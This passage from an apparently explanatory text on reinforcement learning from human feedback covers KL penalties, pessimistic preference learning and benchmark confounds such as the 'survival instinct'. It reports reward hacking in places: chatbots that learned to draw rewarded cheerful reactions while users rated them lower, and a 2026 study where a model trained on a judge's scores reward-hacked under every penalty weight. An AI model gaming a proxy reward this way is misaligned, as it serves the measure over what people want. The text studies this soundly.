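Each word receives its share of the reward, plus a bonus or minus a penalty that depends on the probabilities the two policies give it. If the reference policy gives a word a probability of 0.1 and the new policy gives it 0.2, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69. The team set c to 2, so a reward of about 1.4 offsets this penalty. If the reference probability is 1 in 100,000 and the new policy's is still 0.2, the penalty is 9.9, and offsetting it takes a reward of almost 20. Because Q includes the penalty, a word also loses value if it leads to an implausible sentence later.

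The term − log π also encourages variety, because it is larger for words that the policy rarely picks. Without some encouragement of this kind, chatbots tend to repeat a few dull responses.

The team tried this penalty in ordinary Q-learning and in a variant called Ψ-learning, which also changes how the update values the next state:

Ψ(s, a) = r/c + log π_ref(a|s) + γ log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′)

The policy then picks each word with a probability proportional to exp Ψ. The sum over all possible next words replaces the highest estimate. Since each Ψ contains log π_ref, a word with a very low probability under the reference policy adds almost nothing to the sum. In the example above, errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 made the highest estimate 2 too high. Under the same assumptions, this weighted sum is at most about 0.13 too high, because the errors of many plausible words largely cancel out.

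### The live test

In the first study, 90 crowd workers chatted with the new bots and gave 718 ratings. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7 each, so a bot's total could range from 5 to 35.

The bots with a KL penalty scored 14.0 with Q-learning and 14.7 with Ψ-learning. Plain Q-learning scored 11.9, and adding the lowest-of-five dropout rule gave 11.1. The five averages for plain Q-learning add up to 10.9, so its printed total may be wrong. Either way, the dropout rule had little effect alone, and most of the improvement came from the penalty.

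Batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues had proposed to reduce extrapolation error, received the lowest total, 10.6. It draws candidate words from a model of plausible behavior and picks the one with the highest Q. The MIT team gave it the same language model and the same dropout rule, but its Q-network learned without any penalty and drifted away from normal language. Its estimates for plausible words then became unreliable, so using them to choose among those words produced nearly random text. This result may be unfair to the original method, since the team had to remove a component that works only for continuous actions such as motor speeds.

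### Sentiment and votes

The team also trained bots on one reward at a time, all with the KL penalty. These are the total ratings for some of them in both studies:

| Reward | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's reply | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Up and down votes | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| Laughter in the user's reply | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| Bot asks questions | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| Number of words in the user's reply | 13.7 | not tested |
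| Length of the conversation | 13.6 | not tested |
| Bot avoids repetition | not tested | 15.5 |

In the first study, the bot trained on sentiment performed best, and the one trained on votes was clearly weaker. Jaques and colleagues explain that users seldom voted, even though the instructions encouraged it, so most responses had no vote. Every reply, by contrast, has a sentiment score. This difference in coverage is the main argument for implicit feedback, and companies with large chat products later relied on it too.

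The evidence for sentiment is weaker than it looks in the first column. The 95% margins were about 1.5 points for sentiment and 1.7 for votes, and sentiment was the highest of eight noisy averages, so its lead was probably exaggerated. The lead disappeared in the second study, where the best bot learned to avoid repetition, a rule about the bot's own text that involves no human reaction.

### Less popular than the model they started from

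According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, the new bots' quality ratings did not beat those of the pretrained language model. The 2020 appendix reprints the first study's ratings and adds the pretrained model's missing score of 18.6, almost four points above the best bot trained on combined rewards. That gap is larger than the one between the bots with and without a KL penalty.

The second study included the pretrained model in its main comparison. The team collected 46,061 exchanges, removed profanity, one-character messages and invalid input, and trained on the remaining 45,179. Eighty workers gave 600 ratings, after chatting with each bot for at least six turns. The two right-hand columns give averages in standard deviations above or below the mean. "Reactions" combines signals such as sentiment and laughter.

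| Bot | Total rating | Votes | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 16.0 | +0.27 | −0.04 |
| KL penalty with Q-learning | 12.2 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| KL penalty with Ψ-learning | 11.3 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.2 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with lowest of five | 9.4 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.7 | −0.16 | +0.01 |

The bots trained with a KL penalty drew more of the warm reactions they were rewarded for than the pretrained model did, but users rated them lower. The Ψ-learning bot drew the warmest reactions of all, yet scored almost five points less than the model it started from. So the reactions were not a good measure of what people wanted from a conversation, at least once a bot had learned to produce them.

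The votes did much better as a measure. They ranked the six bots in the same order as the ratings, except that the bottom two were swapped, and the two rankings also agree closely in the first study. Some agreement is expected because the same people voted and rated. But the results suggest that votes can be useful for checking whether training has helped, even when they are too rare to train a bot on.

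Jaques and colleagues did use votes to choose the rewards for the second study. They computed 30 candidate rewards and kept those that were higher for upvoted responses than for downvoted ones. Conversation length, one of the rewards in the first study, failed this test. The method's weakness is that it only finds what tends to accompany a good response. People may laugh after good responses, but a bot that tries to get laughs won't necessarily write good responses.

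Although the combined reward is described as "human feedback", only 20% of its weight came from the sentiment and laughter in users' replies. Another 30% came from the similarity between the bot's response and the user's message, and the remaining half from questions, positive sentiment and lack of repetition in the bot's own text.

Despite that last component, the trained bots repeated themselves more than the pretrained model did, and their ratings fell furthest on diversity. One bot with a KL penalty told a user, "so, i'm so excited, and i'm so excited to meet new people." Jaques said on Talk RL that the bots had become excessively polite and cheerful. The KL penalty does little to prevent this because a friendly greeting is a likely thing to say, so the penalty for falling back on it is small.

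The small log may be part of the problem, along with the rewards. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the bots settled on the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in the data. Their tests on two simple control problems with known rewards, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, suggest that the learning algorithm was not the cause. In the pole task, the method beat plain Q-learning, imitation, batch-constrained Q-learning and the policy that had produced the log, whether that log came from an expert or from a learner that often acted at random. But those problems have only two or three possible actions, so the results don't show how much a larger log would have helped a chatbot.

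The team trained the bots offline but used live conversations to choose the final versions. They saved each bot at three points in training, chatted with all three versions and kept the one they liked best. They chose the weights of the combined reward the same way, from three sets. DeepMind's team also used brief live trials to choose among policies.

### How the KL penalty became standard

Before the chatbots, Jaques and colleagues used the penalty in *Sequence Tutor* (2016) to improve programs that generate sequences, including melodies and molecules. Jaques explained on Talk RL that a program that optimizes molecules only for ease of synthesis will produce long chains of carbon, which are useless as drugs. Penalizing the program for departing from a model of known molecules prevents that.

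OpenAI adopted the idea for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which credited both earlier projects for the penalty but used it with a reward model trained on people's comparisons. People judged only whether a continuation was, for example, cheerful, and the penalty was supposed to keep it coherent and on topic. People preferred the continuations of a model trained with 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 86% of the time. Unlike the MIT bots, this model wrote new text throughout training. For summaries, people chose a model trained with continuing feedback on its new text 71% of the time over one whose feedback was all collected at the start.

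*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) described the same objective as part of a popular recipe. Most systems that train language models on human feedback still use it in 2026, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It is becoming less common where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, because rewards based on such checks are harder to exploit. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of an accompanying course that the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2 through K3 leave it out.

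Penalizing a model for moving away from a good language model still can't make up for a poor reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training a language model on scores from another model that judged its answers. The experiments compared no penalty with four penalty weights, the largest a hundred times the smallest. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in every case.

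## A three-option choice problem: why fitting the preferences is not enough

The MIT chatbots learned from reactions that were a poor measure of what people wanted. But a reward model can go wrong even when people answer honestly, the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, and training finds the best possible fit. This can happen in a problem with just three options and a single decision. Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, meaning that a choice has no later consequences.

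### One lucky win

Suppose people have compared options A and B 10,000 times, and A wins 60% of the time. They have compared C with B only once, and C's true chance of beating B is 10%. Only differences in reward matter, so let B's reward be 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's true reward is then log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and C's is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, which makes A the best option and C by far the worst.

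Maximum likelihood picks the rewards that make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the cross-entropy loss. It gives A a reward of about 0.41, with a typical error of 0.02. C has only one recorded answer to fit. In nine logs out of ten C lost, so its fitted reward falls without limit, which does no harm. In the remaining one C won, and the modeled probability of that answer is 1/(1 + exp(−r)), where r is C's reward. This probability keeps rising as r grows, so the fitted reward goes to infinity.

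A greedy policy always takes the option with the highest fitted reward. In that tenth log it picks C and does 2.6 worse than if it had picked A, so its average loss over all possible logs is 0.26. Another million comparisons of A with B would not change this, because none of them involves C.

In the greenhouse, one lucky trial of the mist raised the mist's estimate from 9 to 12. One lucky preference label can cause a larger overestimate, because it records only which option won, and a single win is consistent with any reward, however high.

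### The linear version

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyzed this failure for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Each option a in situation s has a list of d numbers, φ(s, a), and

r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

where θ is an unknown list of d weights. For a language model, the features might come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed. In the three-option problem each option has one feature of its own, so the weights are simply the three rewards.

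The estimate θ̂ is the maximum likelihood fit under two restrictions. The weights must sum to zero, which fixes the zero point, and their overall size must stay below a set limit. The limit keeps C's fitted reward from going to infinity, but it is still the highest of the three.

The uncertainty in θ̂ depends on which differences people judged. For each comparison, let x be the features of one option minus those of the other, and let Σ be the average of the matrix xxᵀ over all n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights θ* satisfy

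(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ f², where f = c √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)]

Here c is a constant and γ depends on the range of possible rewards. The weights that meet this condition form an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in directions that many comparisons tested and long in the others. The full version also adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ so the formulas work even if the comparisons leave some directions untested.

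Zhu and colleagues proved that greedy policies can fail at any sample size, using four options that can be labeled P, Q, R and S. Two features matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1:

| Option | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| Q | (1, 0) | −1 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 |
| S | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between P and Q, and the last is between Q and R. Q wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, so the greedy policy usually picks P or Q and loses at least 1. Its expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes.

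S, the best option, appears in no comparison. But S differs from R in exactly the way that P differs from Q, so the many comparisons of P with Q also show how much better S is than R. Coverage therefore depends on the features as well as on how often people saw an option, and if the features are wrong, S may only appear to be well covered.

### Scoring by the worst plausible reward

The pessimistic policy of Zhu and colleagues is the one with the highest value under the least favorable weights in the ellipsoid. For a policy π whose choices have average features φ(π), the score is

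score(π) = θ̂ · (φ(π) − v) − f × √[(φ(π) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(π) − v)]

The square root is the coverage number, which is large when few comparisons tested the difference between φ(π) and a fixed reference point v. The formula needs v because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Without it, the penalty could be enormous even for a well-tested option. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common features in the data. In the three-option problem, B is the natural reference point.

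With B as the reference, the coverage number is √(10,001/10,000), or about 1, for A and √10,001, or about 100, for C. Suppose that f is 0.06 and that the limit on the weights lets C's fitted reward reach 3. In the log where C won, the scores are:

| Option | True reward | Fitted reward | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −2.20 | 3 | 6 | −3 |

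The pessimistic policy picks A. With a hundred times as many comparisons of A and B, f would be ten times smaller and A's penalty would fall to 0.006. C's coverage number would be ten times larger, so its penalty would remain 6.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. If the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, no policy's score exceeds its true value relative to v. The chosen policy has the highest score, so its true value is at least the best policy's score. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's value and its score, which is at most twice its penalty:

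loss ≤ 2c √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)] × (coverage number of the best policy)

The bound halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. It grows with the number of features d, and slowly with the required confidence. The factor γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward gaps that the model allows. When one option almost always wins, further wins add little information about the size of the gap, so large gaps are hard to estimate. If the largest allowed gap rises from 3 to 6, γ becomes 18 times smaller, and keeping the same bound takes about 335 times as many comparisons.

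The last factor involves only the best policy, so it doesn't matter how little information the log contains about C. This condition is called single-policy coverage. A greedy policy generally needs all-policy coverage, meaning enough data on every option that might look good by chance. A simpler coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all actions, of the policy's probability of taking an action to that action's share of the log. A makes up half of the options shown in the log, so the coefficient is about 2 for always picking A, and it is 20,002 for always picking C.

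Zhu and colleagues also proved that, among problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the pessimistic bound by more than a constant factor. They simulated the four-option problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times at each size. The pessimistic policy's loss shrank toward zero as the data grew, but the greedy policy's did not.

### Comparisons of whole sequences

Most logs record sequences of decisions. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the pessimistic approach to comparisons between trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. The reward model can come from any class of functions, including neural networks, and can score a trajectory as a whole instead of adding up rewards for each step.

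Their method, FREEHAND, first fits the reward by maximum likelihood. It then keeps every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a fixed slack of the best. Finally, it computes each policy's advantage over a reference distribution of trajectories under the kept function least favorable to that policy, and picks the policy with the largest result. In the three-option problem with a slack of 3, the worst plausible reward is 0.36 for A and about −3 for C, so the method again picks A.

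The bound compares the learned policy with any target policy that the log covers. For N comparisons it is

loss ≤ √[c C² κ² log(size of the reward class) / N]

where κ plays the role of 1/γ. The coverage coefficient C measures how much larger a reward function's error can be on the target policy than on the logged pairs. If the reference distribution comes from the log, C is zero when the target is the logged behavior itself. With high probability the learned policy is then at least as good as that behavior. When the effects of actions are unknown, FREEHAND also keeps a set of plausible transition models, which adds a second error term that grows with the length of the task.

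Learning from trajectory comparisons takes more coverage than learning from recorded step rewards, as a two-step greenhouse problem shows. Suppose one grower always vents in the morning and mists in the afternoon, and another does the reverse. The log contains plenty of data on both actions at both times. People who compare the two kinds of day find them equally good. They would do so whether venting is better by 1 at both times or misting is, so no number of comparisons can show whether to vent all day or mist all day. With recorded step rewards, one day of each kind would be enough to tell.

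Zhan and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. Even if every state and action is well covered and the true reward is a sum over steps, in some cases every method's expected loss stays above a constant, however many comparisons it has. In the worst case, the log has to cover whole trajectories. If a target policy takes the logged action twice as often as the log does at each of ten steps, it follows that trajectory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often. Over the 144 ten-minute steps in a day, the ratio is about 2 × 10⁴³. Simple reward models can need much less coverage, because comparisons of some trajectories also inform the estimates for others.

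If people compare single actions by their long-term value, assuming the best decisions afterwards, the data don't have to cover whole trajectories. Such comparisons can also avoid a factor in the bound that grows exponentially with the length of the task. But they are harder for people to make. A grower would have to predict whether misting at noon will lead to mold the next day, instead of judging which of two recorded days went better.

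### When the assumptions fail

These guarantees require the true reward to lie in the set of plausible ones, which may not happen if the preference model is wrong. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. Suppose they are right, but a designer's model omits this randomness. The model predicts that an option whose true reward is 5 above B's will beat B 99.3% of the time. It wins only 94.4% of the time, so its fitted reward settles at about 2.8 above B's. More data then shrinks the ellipsoid around that estimate until it no longer contains the true value. The guarantee therefore fails, although the options are still ranked correctly in this case.

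Disagreement among labelers causes a different problem. A's 60% win rate might mean that everyone slightly prefers A, or that 60% of people strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. The fitted reward is the same either way. Disagreement can even make a consistent ranking impossible. Suppose a third of people rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same reward, so it predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

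*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) allows for such cycles by modeling the probability of each preference directly, without rewards. The aim is to find a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest competitor. In the cycle above, with a reference policy that treats the options equally, that policy picks each option a third of the time. The policy still depends only on average preferences, so we can't tell from it which people are unhappy with the result.

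Corrupted labels do the most damage where data are scarce. In a log where C lost its one comparison, changing that label makes the greedy policy pick C. More than 1,000 labels would have to change to make B look better than A. Pessimism protects against the false win for C, but not against widespread errors in the comparisons of A and B, because the set of plausible rewards there is narrow.

Computing the set is also a problem. Zhu and colleagues note that their method may not work directly with a neural network, and their error bound for nonlinear rewards includes a term that more data does not remove. FREEHAND works with neural networks in theory, but Zhan and colleagues describe its final optimization as computationally hard in general.

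### Practical versions

Xu and Denil tried the simplest substitute for a confidence set, which is to take the lowest score from several reward models (an ensemble). But if all the models fit the log in which C won, they will probably all rate C highly. One remedy is to train each model on a random resample of the comparisons. A resample of 10,001 comparisons leaves out C's only comparison 37% of the time, so in an ensemble of five, at least one model is trained without it about 90% of the time. However, that model's score for C depends on its random starting weights rather than on any evidence, so the score may still be too high.

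An even simpler approach is to constrain the actions. In *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024) first train a policy to imitate the log, then forbid any action whose probability under that policy is below a threshold. For continuous actions, they allow only a small range around the imitated action. The final policy maximizes the learned reward within these limits. With a threshold of 1%, this rule would exclude C whether it had won or lost.

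Xu and colleagues report that, on simulated control tasks with synthetic labels, their method always found a better policy than the one that generated the data. The final stage of training assumes access to the environment's transitions, so the policy can still interact with the simulator even though the preferences are fixed.

Adversarial training stays closer to the theory. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty:

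maximize over π, minimize over r: value of π under r − value of the reference under r − β × log-likelihood of the labels under r

Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the reward function to lower the policy's advantage over the reference without making the labels too improbable. In the three-option problem, C's reward could fall a long way while fitting only one label badly, whereas lowering A's would make thousands of labels less probable. This version also needs new trajectories from the current policy, so it requires a simulator or a learned model of the environment. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents another adversarial method, with a theoretical guarantee that matches FREEHAND's in the number of labeled comparisons it needs.

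### When a KL penalty is enough

Recent theory shows when a KL penalty can replace pessimism. The best policy under the penalty is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, this policy takes each action at most exp(1/β) times as often as the reference policy does. Wu and colleagues point out that a log that covers the reference policy therefore covers every policy that could be optimal. They prove that the plain maximum likelihood fit is then good enough without pessimism.

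Their guarantee also has the advantage that the number of comparisons needed to keep the loss below ε grows as 1/ε, rather than 1/ε² as in the bounds above. However, this loss includes the KL penalty, so a small loss doesn't necessarily mean a high reward. The number of comparisons also contains the factor (6/β) × exp(2/β + 1), which is about 120 at β = 1 and about 79 billion at β = 0.1.

The three-option problem shows why both β and the reference policy matter. Suppose C won its comparison and has a fitted reward of 3, and that the reference policy picks each option as often as it appears in the log. At β = 1, the new policy picks C only 0.08% of the time, but at β = 0.1 it picks C almost always. If the reference policy instead picks each option a third of the time, the new policy picks C 89% of the time even at β = 1, because the log barely covers this reference policy.

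*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a single-decision example in which a plain fit fails, even with the penalty, because the data cover only the best policy. Adding pessimism solves the problem, and *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that single-policy coverage is then sufficient and necessary for the faster 1/ε rate.

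*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that limiting the KL divergence reduces the number of policies the data must cover, but does not limit how much more often a policy takes a particular action than the reference policy does. If the reference policy picks C once in 20,002 choices and the new policy picks it 1% of the time, the new policy picks C 200 times as often, yet the KL divergence is only 0.04.

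The χ² divergence is the average, under the reference policy, of the squared ratio of the two policies' probabilities, minus 1. In the same case, it is about 2. For a policy that always picks C, the KL divergence is 9.9 and the χ² divergence is 20,001. Some theorists therefore prefer a χ²-type penalty. The 2025 analysis of f-divergences shows that penalties with such strong curvature can reach the 1/ε rate without pessimism or any coverage condition. But the guarantee again applies to the penalized objective, and a strong penalty may just keep the policy close to its reference.

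Coverage still matters for learning the best policy from preferences. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the worst-case error of any purely offline preference method. The bound grows with the coverage coefficient divided by the number of comparisons, up to a ceiling.

### What pessimism costs

Suppose instead that C truly beats B 90% of the time. Its reward is then 2.20, compared with A's 0.41. If C wins its only comparison, the log is identical to the one with the lucky win, so the pessimistic policy still picks A and gives up 1.79 in reward. Under FREEHAND's rule with a slack of 3, C would need seven straight wins before its worst plausible reward exceeded A's, which would happen slightly less than half the time even with its 90% win rate.

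Whether this caution helps depends on how often rarely tried options are good. Suppose half of them resemble this better C and half resemble the original C. After a single win, C is 90% likely to be the good kind, and picking it earns 1.35 more on average than picking A. If only one in a hundred is good, C is about 8% likely to be the good kind after a win, and picking it earns 2.24 less on average than picking A.

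No rule based on the log alone can avoid this tradeoff. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* cites a result that the greedy rule has the same optimal worst-case rate, over all bandit problems of this kind, as rules that adjust for uncertainty. Pessimism has an advantage when the log covers a good policy well. Such coverage is a reasonable assumption if competent people produced the log, but less so if they avoided an option out of habit. In longer tasks, pessimism also favors staying near recorded behavior, which can produce good results even when the rewards are meaningless.

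When the recorded behavior is fixed but people are still available to judge it, the easiest remedy is to ask them for more comparisons involving C. With five comparisons between C and B instead of one, the chance that the original C looks at least as good as A falls from 10% to under 1%. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing options whose differences the existing data cover poorly. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two ways of choosing which logged trajectories to ask about, at random or by uncertainty.

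## Simulated control benchmarks: good policies from meaningless rewards

A pessimistic algorithm keeps its policy close to behavior that is well represented in the logged data. In some widely used simulated tasks, this produces a good policy even when the rewards carry no information, so a high score on such a task is weak evidence that the algorithm learned what people wanted.

Shin and colleagues found this problem while preparing to test offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL), their method in which people compare segments from a fixed log. They planned to use D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated tasks, with the recorded rewards hidden. Before doing so, they checked whether the tasks needed rewards at all.

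### Zeros in place of rewards

They trained policies on each log with the true rewards, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to the log's average. The table gives some results for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), one of the four offline algorithms they tried. Hopper is a one-legged robot, HalfCheetah is a running robot, and Maze2D is a ball that has to reach a goal.

| Log | True rewards | Constant | Zeros | Random policy | Degradation |
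|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20% |
| Maze2D, medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86% |

The last column estimates how much of the score depends on informative rewards:

degradation = (true − best uninformed score) / (true − worst uninformed score)

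The uninformed scores come from the constant reward, the all-zero reward and a random policy. A negative result counts as zero. For Maze2D, the formula gives (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5), or 86%. The ball in that log travels between random points, so a program can't identify which destination matters without rewards.

Each score is an average of only three training runs, so Hopper's small gain from the constant reward could easily be due to chance. The drop in Maze2D is much harder to explain that way.

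Shin and colleagues kept five tasks with a degradation of about 20% or more for their main experiments. One of them, a kitchen task with a robot arm, barely fits that criterion because its score, to one decimal place, was 0.3 with both true rewards and zero rewards.

Whether a benchmark passes the constant-reward test also depends on the algorithm. On a HalfCheetah log from many stages of one robot's training, a constant reward lowered AWR's score only from 4,138 to 3,935. With conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions outside the log, the score fell from 5,603 to 1,145.

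AWR's behavior has a simple explanation. The algorithm imitates the logged actions but gives each one a weight:

weight = exp(advantage / β)

When all rewards are zero, all advantages are zero too, so AWR gives every action a weight of 1 and simply imitates the data. If a competent policy produced the data, the learned policy is fairly competent too.

A constant positive reward can add information if some episodes end early. A Hopper episode stops when the robot falls. Suppose one recorded robot stayed up for 100 more steps and another, from a similar position, for 10. With a reward of 1 per step and no discounting, their returns are 100 and 10, so AWR gives more weight to the actions of the robot that stayed up longer. This probably explains why the constant positive reward did better than zero rewards on all five Hopper logs.

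A constant negative reward should have the opposite effect on AWR, because shorter episodes then have higher returns. But with more pessimistic algorithms, even a reward that punishes staying upright can produce a robot that rarely falls.

### The survival instinct

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies to study this effect. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Hopper normally receives 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus a bonus for forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The negated reward therefore penalizes both staying upright and moving forward.

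The scores below are averages over ten training runs of ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm. On this scale a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Log | Imitation | True rewards | Zeros | Random rewards | Negated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many stages of training | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
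| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

In the first row, policies trained on any of the three meaningless rewards did better than those trained on the true ones. The half-trained robot in that log stayed up for 457 steps on average. The policy trained on negated rewards stayed up for 998 of a possible 1,000.

Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call a survival instinct, which comes from the way pessimism treats the end of an episode. Suppose the negated reward is −1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying upright forever is then worth −10. If the log stops just before a fall, a pessimistic algorithm assigns a very low value to what follows, say −20. Falling after one more step is then worth −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19, so the policy stays upright. If the log instead marked the fall as the end of the episode, with no further rewards, falling would be worth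 −1 and the policy would fall at once.

The penalty also affects decisions made long before the fall. An action may be common in the log and still lead, ten steps later, to a state beyond which the log has no data. An imitator copies that action, but a pessimistic algorithm learns to avoid it because it carries the low value back through the earlier steps, just as bootstrapping carries back an overestimate.

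Li and colleagues express this as a constrained problem:

maximize: value under the recorded reward
subject to: no time spent on states and actions outside the log

They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem, even though nobody programmed the constraint. For a wrong reward to produce a good policy, the log must also cover everything the best policy would do. And it must have what they call a positive bias, meaning that every policy that solves the constrained problem for the wrong reward also does well under the true one.

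A log of perfect behavior has a positive bias because a policy can stay within the logged behavior only by behaving perfectly. Mediocre behavior can also produce a log with a positive bias if longer episodes are better. The Hopper log from a half-trained policy fits this condition closely, since an episode's score is almost proportional to its length.

The failures in the table follow the same pattern. The Hopper log from many stages of training contains several ways to stay upright, some of them poor, so the reward has to distinguish between them. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones. On the mixed HalfCheetah log, training with wrong rewards scored lower than imitation.

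Two details of the experiment make the effect look somewhat stronger than it would be in practice. Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each log and each reward, mostly different strengths of pessimism, and kept the one with the best true score, so the policies trained on meaningless rewards had some help from the real ones. They also deleted the falls from the Hopper data, because an algorithm could otherwise treat lying on the ground as a well-recorded place to stay. The deletion had little effect on ATAC when it was trained with the true rewards, and it scored 88.1 afterward. Other algorithms were much less robust to wrong rewards. On a log from a half-trained two-legged walker, CQL scored 81.4 with the true rewards and 2.0 when every reward was set to zero.

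A related bias appears in tasks with a goal. Li and colleagues recorded a simulated arm on 15 Meta-World tasks. They marked each success as a state that lasts forever and cut off failures after 500 steps. When the task was to insert a peg, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 92% with negated ones, while imitation succeeded 58% of the time. When the task was to push an object into a hole, zero rewards lowered ATAC's success rate from 80% to 36%. The bias generally disappears in the original version of Meta-World, where every episode lasts 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds.

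### A safeguard and a confound

This robustness is useful to someone who wants a working policy, because it suggests that careful selection of the logged data can partly make up for a poor reward. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks by deleting every step that broke a safety rule and running ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. One of these, ATAC, stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks. The best specialized algorithm for each task, which also had access to the unsafe steps, did so on seven.

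The same mechanism can preserve bad habits. If the growers in the greenhouse example always left the vents shut at night, a pessimistic policy would leave them shut too, even if the reward model correctly scored opening them higher. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in a log may likewise survive relabeling with better rewards.

A more varied log reduces this danger but makes the policy depend more on its reward. The log for DeepMind's robot arm, for example, mixed several tasks with random movement, so staying close to the logged behavior would not have been enough to stack a block, and errors in the reward model mattered a great deal.

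For someone who wants to know whether feedback worked, the survival instinct is a confound. A policy trained on people's preferences might score 90 on Hopper, but so does a policy trained on zeros. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control, and they propose a measure of a log's bias:

estimated bias = best possible score / (best possible score − lowest score from the wrong rewards)

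If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's results give 11.8 for Hopper's half-trained log and 1.7 for the mixed HalfCheetah log. Calculating the measure requires the true reward, so it is useful only for benchmarks. Someone with a log but no reward can't use it to check whether the log is safe to learn from.

Another control is to teach two incompatible behaviors from one log. Training on meaningless rewards might happen to produce one of them, but the same training can't produce both.

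### Preferences that change the behavior

Shin and colleagues did this with CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions and let every episode run for 200 steps, even if the pole fell or the cart left the screen. Episode length therefore carried no information. From preferences over segments of this log, they trained three policies:

| Behavior | Steps out of 200 in the log | Steps out of 200 after training |
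|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced, cart in view | 23 | 111 |
| Pole spinning clockwise, cart in view | 71 | 128 |
| Pole spinning counterclockwise, cart in view | 72 | 190 |

A pole can't spin in both directions at once, so the preferences must account for much of the difference between the two spinning policies. The maze experiment described earlier provides similar evidence, because the researchers used the same log to teach counterclockwise laps, a Z-shaped path, the outline of a digital 2 and a preference for the top of the maze. In another maze, they used 25 chosen comparisons to train a policy that takes the ball on a longer route around a forbidden area.

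OPRL requests preference labels for the pairs of segments on which its reward models (seven in these experiments) split most evenly over which segment is better. This rule ignores how confident the models are. If half of them give segment A a 55% chance of being preferred and half give it 45%, that counts as maximum disagreement, even though their predictions barely differ.

Information gain, an alternative rule, takes confidence into account. It is the uncertainty of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average uncertainty of its members. A pair scores about 100 times as high when the models predict 95% and 5% as when they predict 55% and 45%. Even so, simple disagreement gave better policies on three of the five selected tasks.

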